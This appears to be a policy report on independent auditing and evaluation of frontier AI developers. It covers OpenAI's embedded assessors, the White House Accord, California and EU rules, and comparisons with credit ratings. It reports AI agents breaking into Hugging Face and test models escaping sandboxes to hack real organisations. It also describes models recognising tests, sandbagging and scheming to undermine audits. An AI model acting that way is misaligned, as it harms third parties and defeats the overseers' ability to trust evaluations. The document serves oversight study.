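In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days among the three of them.

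The agents had left far more material than three people could read in that time, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. The investigators admitted in their published report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details, was wrong or was hard to understand. Mother Jones is a critical source whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators themselves reported the limits it describes.

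The investigators could not impose penalties or order changes. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and cited the breach as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test those claims.

OpenAI also dismissed three of its own safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR report. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated reason was some form of improper information-sharing during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now hesitate to talk to an outside investigator.

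### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Later that month OpenAI published principles for assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

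- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring still needs an agreement on its scope.
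- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI watch training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

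thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes such an agreement. Transluce accepts no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those approved get access to a handful of models, at least one of them not available outside OpenAI, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may publish what it requested, what it got and how any refusal affected its conclusions.

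Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If those models behave worse than the released ones, the public will not learn it from this report.

A complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In 2025 Delaware's attorney general required, as a condition of OpenAI's restructuring, that this committee be able to halt a model's release, so a bad finding can reach people who can act on it. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and Transluce's terms do not require it to act.

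An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but a true account with no records behind it may never reach the public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain limits on its conclusions an essential part of the deal.

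Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Its staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

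OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. One of its managers said that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, since few outsiders have seen such material. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access.

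thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is closer to what an auditor does, and the White House has asked for auditors.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four commitments. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor that assesses them, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

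Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it. The auditor reports to the directors, and none of the four commitments requires its findings to be published. The Accord is voluntary and only suggests that these steps might become law "over time". The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, so they will help write the rules that their auditors apply. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

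Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due.

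OpenAI said publicly that its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the Accord (ITPro), but those agreements do not clearly provide the auditor. Testing whether a model deceives its users is different from checking that each control across the company operated as intended, and an assessor with access to one training run cannot check controls across the company.

### State laws on AI auditors

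California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to have an audit, as Mondaq explains.

From 1 January 2029, anyone in California who sells or conducts audits of the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. AB 1405 bars auditors from accepting an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The audit report must describe the audit's limitations, the fixes for any deficiencies, and whether the company kept to its own safety standards. The agency can deregister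 auditors that break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organizations, or IVOs, which the agency will designate for their expertise. A developer sued over harm from its model can cite an audit under the law, but the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a stronger version of the bill, in which meeting an IVO's standards would have shielded developers from liability. It also wrongly reports that the bill failed.

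According to AI Frontiers, developers under IVO schemes would typically select and pay the organisation that certifies them. California does not prevent this, but it requires IVOs to disclose any funding sources that bear on their independence in yearly reports to the agency and the legislature.

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. It must open the register of auditors in 2027, but Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. Newsom also asked for recommendations, due by 16 November 2026, on whether the state should place IVOs inside frontier developers' offices and have them verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

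In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. A company that wants a certificate can still choose among the approved IVOs. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either state in one respect, because it requires safety audits. Crowell & Moring's account of the recent state laws lists only Illinois as doing so.

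### The FRONTIER Act and the European rules

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. AI Frontiers includes the bill among the schemes under which developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Unless Congress passes the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

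The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing a "systemic risk", to evaluate them and reduce the dangers they find. A code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 explains how developers can comply. Under the code, developers appoint independent external evaluators, unless they can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers send full reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish summaries when the public needs the information to assess or reduce the risk. Signing the code is optional, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

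The developer chooses and pays these evaluators, but the Act also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can do this if a company's documents do not settle whether it has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. The voluntary American arrangements give outsiders no comparable power.

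### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker may see | Who decides on publication | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors; METR accepts access and tokens | Internal data and interviews | METR, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Anthropic decides |
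| METR's employee-level access at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, as above | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | METR, with narrow redactions | METR can publish it; Anthropic decides what to change |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer, by agreeing to the tests | British taxpayers | What the developer agrees to share | The institute and the developer | The developer decides |
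| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | What six days on site allowed | The investigators published a report | OpenAI decides |
| OpenAI's November 2026 agreements | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing | Agreed models, records and, for some, approved staff | The assessors, subject to redactions | Transluce's full report goes to a board committee |
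| White House Accord | The company | Presumably the company | Internal controls and monitoring | No duty to publish | The auditor reports to independent directors |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | Typically the company | Controls needed to comply with state law | IVOs report yearly to the state on their methods and funding | The report must describe fixes; a court may consider the audit |
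| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Typically the developer, among licensed IVOs | Typically the developer | How the developer manages risk | IVOs report to federal overseers | Federal overseers learn of it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, or the Commission for its own checks | Whoever appoints the checker | The model and, for the Commission, its source code | Full reports go to the AI Office; the developer publishes summaries where needed | The Commission can order changes, restrict the model or impose a fine |

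## Which of these failures would recur in AI oversight

Frontier developers choose most of their outside checkers and control most of what those checkers see, as banks did when they sold mortgage securities. Other conditions behind the earlier failures are weaker in AI, because some of the best-known evaluators take no fees from developers and few laws require anyone to rely on their findings. AI also brings problems that bond analysts did not face, such as models that may behave differently when someone tests them.

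### Payment in fees and in access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside audits of frontier developers and devotes an appendix to the risks of letting the audited company pay. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that already test models, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in the idea. They still warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up "rubber stamping".

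Dependence on client fees is a particular danger in AI because there are so few possible clients. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor as dependent on any client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An audit firm that earned equal fees from only the six companies that signed the White House Accord would get 16.7% from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could also take on smaller AI companies.

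METR and Transluce take no fees, but they need access to unreleased models to do this work. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. In the honesty condition, p × V > g, that access is part of g, because a lenient report helps to keep it. Researchers have measured a similar effect in bond ratings, but nobody has measured this one.

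The clearest AI case of undisclosed funding involves a test rather than an audit. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and received it only in time for the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model that December. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% on the test, while earlier models had scored below 2%.

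Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems did not know that OpenAI was funding the work. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Nothing public shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not confirm that OpenAI had kept it. A developer can also gain from a test without training on it, for example by using the scores to choose between versions of a model.

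Epoch's remedy was the set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. If a model did much worse on those than on the others, that would be reason to suspect it had benefited from seeing the others' solutions. But 50 problems can show only a large gap, because a model that can really solve 25% of such problems could score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on them by chance.

### Publishing the best of many results

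Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by votes from visitors, who ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many versions of a model there and published only one score. The researchers counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten by Google in the same period. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

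This is close to rating shopping, except that the developer picks among its own products instead of among checkers. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, some would score higher by luck. To test the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance easily explains the gap, but four other models ranked between the two copies. That margin implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average two standard deviations above the middle, so the best-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high on average.

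Arena, which runs the leaderboard, put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It said the bias fades because a released model keeps collecting votes after the selection. If half the votes behind a score are new, the bias roughly halves. Arena also said that any developer could test several versions. For developers that tested more than ten at once, it promised to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Arena was right to dismiss the researchers' estimate that private testing could add 100 points. That figure came from a simulation, and the paper's results are inconsistent, with a gain of 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for twenty in another.

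The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena had not answered the main complaint, that developers could test dozens of versions and keep the weaker scores secret. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. Under a policy that Arena (also known as LMArena) updated in September 2025, the leaderboard lists only generally available models. This stops a developer from getting a ranking for a version nobody else can use, but it does not reveal how many versions the developer tried.

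Secret selection may matter less than random noise. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. They tested 394 claims that one model was better than the one ranked just below it. Only three passed an ordinary statistical test, even without adjusting for hidden versions. Larger gaps between models may still be real, but a customer who chooses the first model over the second because of its rank may be relying on chance.

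These leaderboards mostly measure how capable or popular a model is. Selective reporting would be harder to spot in safety testing, because the contracts are usually confidential and, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers sometimes do not disclose who the evaluators were. If a developer commissioned three assessments and mentioned only the mildest, outsiders would have no way to know. Requiring developers to list every assessment they commission would help, but it would not stop an evaluator from softening its report to win the next contract, a problem Griffin and colleagues found in CDO ratings.

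### What a certificate would be worth

Credit ratings gained value as a regulatory licence, but AI evaluations have little such value so far. In California and Connecticut, a good audit would help a developer only in court. Customers can ignore a leaderboard they no longer trust, whereas insurers had to keep using ratings to satisfy capital rules.

If a certificate protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would want it even if the audit behind it was poor, and would prefer the verifier most likely to grant it. The verifier would lose little business if customers learned that its audits were poor, because its clients would be paying for the legal protection. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. But they suggest that governments should require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and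 defence. This would also create a kind of licence, though a government department can read an audit report and still refuse to buy, while the old capital rules accepted any approved grade.

A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* notes that the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit requirement can therefore fail without any dishonesty if it covers too little.

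### One contractor for four developers

The FAA delegated part of its duty to inspect aircraft to Boeing's employees. American AI developers have no comparable inspector, so they run most of their safety tests themselves and hire outsiders for some of the rest. One is Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests how well AI models can hack. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that Irregular has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million from investors. In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in a sealed environment and asks it to break into a target.

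In 2026 a setup mistake left some of these environments connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have got online, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In an incident separate from the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI model attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Meta's and Google's models were also involved in breaches.

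This did not require anyone to be lenient. In the earlier cases, bad checking let a dangerous product through, but here the check itself caused the harm. Irregular was a separate company, so rules against testing one's own product would not have prevented the mistake. Because four developers had hired the same small firm, one error affected all of them.

The public learned about the breaches slowly. Irregular told the four companies in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic announced its incidents at the end of that month, Meta followed in early August, and Google was last, in September. When a reporter asked Irregular on 7 August whether other clients were affected, it declined to say (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A contractor has an obvious reason to keep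 its clients' secrets, but Irregular was the first to know that the four incidents had a common cause, and it left each client to decide when to tell the public about its part.

### Evidence that the company or the model controls

Merck gave the FDA a count of deaths that made Vioxx look safer than the company's own analysis did. An AI evaluator is in a weaker position than the FDA was, because it usually sees only what a voluntary agreement allows. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower two, the auditor depends to some extent on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Current audits therefore might not catch an omission like Merck's.

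One remedy that needs no new technology is to borrow a rule from financial auditing. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need must say so in their opinion or refuse to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw the same kind of adverse conclusion when a company withholds something without a good reason. The terms that Transluce and Apollo negotiated already let them report a company's refusals, but if an auditor reports a refusal without drawing a conclusion from it, readers have to guess how serious it is.

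The model itself may also distort the evidence. Factories in Gujarat could run their filters harder on the day of an audit, but only if a manager decided to. A model may recognise a test and behave better, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities (*sandbagging*), without anyone at the company intending it. It may also have seen the test questions during training. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies promise not to train on evaluators' tests, and that evaluators plant distinctive text in the tests to check later whether a model has seen them. This helps with leaked questions but not with a model that recognises a test from its general style.

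A January 2026 paper said AI systems would apparently not be capable of very sophisticated scheming to undermine an audit for at least a few months. Those months have passed, and neither a good score nor a reassuring interview with a model is now enough on its own. Evaluators also need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and developers control those records too.

### Audits that go out of date

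No law gives AI evaluators a deadline like the FDA's, but developers' release plans similarly limit the time for testing. There is little evidence on whether this makes the testing worse. Nobody has compared models tested in a hurry with models tested without time pressure, as Carpenter and colleagues did with drugs.

A bigger difference from drug review is that the product keeps changing. A developer may retrain a model, change its instructions or connect it to new tools within weeks, whereas an approved tablet stays the same. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Yet they expect the kind of audit they recommend for the most advanced developers to cost $1 million or more and take several months, so parts of the report could be out of date before the auditor signs it.

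One proposal is to match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when the conditions behind it changed. This would avoid a weakness of credit ratings, where an agency had to admit a mistake before it could downgrade a bond. But auditors and developers have not agreed on how large a change to a model must be to invalidate its certificate, and a developer would have reason to call most changes small.

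### A small circle of experts

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for the specialised organisations that test frontier AI. In January 2026, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20, so the six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI would have been at least 30% of its workforce. In a field that small, the evaluators and the people they evaluate often know one another.

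*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes two such ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The funding point is relevant but does not address personal loyalty. The timing means the investigator was not judging OpenAI while her spouse sat on its foundation's board, but it does not show when he and OpenAI began discussing the role.

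Critics disagree about which way such ties push an evaluator. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also attacked evaluators, including people at METR, for their links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If those links had any effect, they would make an evaluator harsher. METR has published findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the companies. But two organisations could disagree in public and still share assumptions that neither questions.

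The companies' influence on government policy is a better reason to worry about capture. The White House prefers that the industry police itself, and one official told Axios that the companies have the most expertise. The signatories of the Accord will help set the standards that their auditors apply. This policy meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, since it suits companies that want to avoid binding rules. The evidence that the companies caused the policy is much weaker, and the administration may simply dislike regulation. The same official complained that the leading developers "haven't agreed on anything", and said that they were free to slow down their own models if the danger was so great.

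People who want to become auditors also help to design the rules. According to AI Frontiers, the nonprofit Fathom drafted model legislation for independent verification organisations and backed California's SB 813. One of Fathom's staff also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their knowledge is useful, but compulsory audits would bring auditors business even if the audits did little good. Brundage and colleagues recognise this risk, and want people from outside the AI and auditing industries to have a large say in any body that oversees the auditors.

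### When AI checks AI

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to examine other models, as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach did. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that independence then has to cover more than who controls and pays the auditor. An AI auditor that comes from the same model family as the system it checks, or shares its training data or safety filters, will tend to miss the same faults.

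The formula that gave the risk of a senior mortgage tranche applies here too. If two checkers each miss a fraction p of all faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the fraction that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, 55 get past both checkers instead of 10.

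Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that some faults are invisible to every checker that shares the relevant components, while the checkers miss other faults independently. With the figures above, about 5.3% of all faults fall into the invisible group, and the results are as follows:

| Number of checkers | Faults all of them miss, if independent | Faults all of them miss, if correlated at 0.5 |
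|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | Practically none | 5.3% |

A less skilled second checker whose blind spots differ from the first's can be more useful than a skilled one that shares them. If the first checker missed 10% of faults and the second independently missed 30%, only 3% would get past both.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but research that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite suggests it is reasonable. In that research, nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. A different company's model may therefore be less independent than an evaluator expects. Using one could also send a developer's secrets to a rival's system, unless the evaluator runs the model on its own computers.

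Human reviewers do not share a model's components, but they can still find the same problems hard. In one experiment, separate programmers wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that their model leaves out this shared difficulty, so a human check would probably do somewhat worse than the "independent" column of the table suggests. Having people repeat a sample of the AI auditor's most important checks is still worthwhile, because it is the easiest way to discover what the auditor misses.

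### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, the body that inspects the auditors of public companies. It would write standards, accredit AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether both reach the same conclusion.

An overseer would need inspectors as skilled as the auditors, and would have to hire them from the same few hundred people. It would also be exposed to politics, as the PCAOB was when the SEC named a new chairman and new members in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove its board members. This would make it harder for one administration to weaken the overseer, but governments that disagree about AI might leave it without a board.

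Elon Musk has suggested a quicker alternative, in which American and Chinese developers would review one another's models. Rivals know where to look for faults, but if they expect to be reviewed in turn, they have a reason to go easy on each other. American audit firms reviewed one another before 2002, and this did not expose Arthur Andersen. Axios reports that some people think developers would compete too fiercely to agree to review one another.

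Langenbucher wants AI checkers to disclose their general methods and standards, but to publish only a compact certificate or score for each client. She also wants the client company to have an internal body, similar to a board's audit committee, that could translate between the engineers, the lawyers and the outside checker, and help directors understand technical warnings. The compact score would protect trade secrets, but investors in mortgage securities also had a compact score, the letter grade, and it told them little about what could go wrong.

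### Pooled payment and assigned auditors

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay auditors without letting the audited company control the payment. Insurers, business customers in high-stakes industries, or a fund run by a regulator could pay, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. They do not recommend a particular option, because there is little evidence on how well such schemes work, but they wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026.

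Money should not be the main obstacle. Two audits a year for each of the six Accord companies, at $1 million per audit, would cost $12 million in total, and companies of this size could easily afford several times that. Whoever runs the fund would have to set the levy without negotiating it with the companies. The FDA negotiates its fees with drug companies every few years, and a similar arrangement here would give the industry back some of its influence.

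Assigning auditors would be harder in AI than in the Gujarat trial, which could draw them at random because many firms were able to measure the same pollutants. AI evaluators are specialists, and a team that studies deception cannot replace one that studies biological weapons. A fund could instead assign a lead auditor, who would be responsible for the whole audit and hire the specialists. An assigned auditor can still examine only what the company lets it see, so this remedy also requires a legal right of access.

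### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers prefers to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. This would correct the main fault in the arrangement, that the party choosing the auditor usually prefers good news. Brundage and colleagues also think insurers deserve particular attention as the ones to pay for audits. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in this remedy too.

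The main objection concerns the largest accidents, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident would cost the public $100 billion, the policy pays at most $1 billion, and a safety measure would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. The measure is worth $500 million to the public but only $5 million to the insurer. If it cost the developer $20 million and the developer threatened to switch insurers, the insurer would not insist on it. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary harms from AI in use, and less well for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

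Insurers can also misjudge risks when their own money is at stake, as AIG did with CDOs before 2008. AI insurers have even less experience to base prices on, and some insurers are already trying to exclude AI from their policies. Compulsory insurance could still improve how developers handle frequent, moderate harms, because these would soon give insurers claims to learn from.

### Cooling-off periods and government testing

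A cooling-off period stops people from auditing a company soon after working for it, or from joining a company soon after auditing it. The studies of SEC lawyers and patent examiners suggest that such rules matter most where few people see the decisions, which is the case for confidential AI evaluations. But the field is so small that a long ban would exclude many of the people who understand how frontier models work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees could do narrow technical work for an audit but not lead it. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company, and everyone else would disclose theirs. Family ties need a different rule, such as requiring the auditor to disclose them and step aside from that company's audit.

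Governments could avoid most of the payment problem by testing models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, more people than METR and Apollo had together in January. Its American counterpart has far fewer resources. A government tester can also handle secrets that a private evaluator should not see, such as instructions for making weapons. But ministers can change its priorities, and because the White House prefers that companies police themselves, American testers have little backing if a company refuses to cooperate.

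A government tester could also check the private evaluators by repeating a random sample of their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This would be easier in one respect than rechecking pollution, because a chimney's emissions may change within a week, while a developer can save an exact copy of a model for the second tester. The first evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, to prevent the developer from supplying a better-behaved copy. The second tester would also need a legal right to the saved copy. The European Commission could demand the copy under the AI Act, but the British institute could not.
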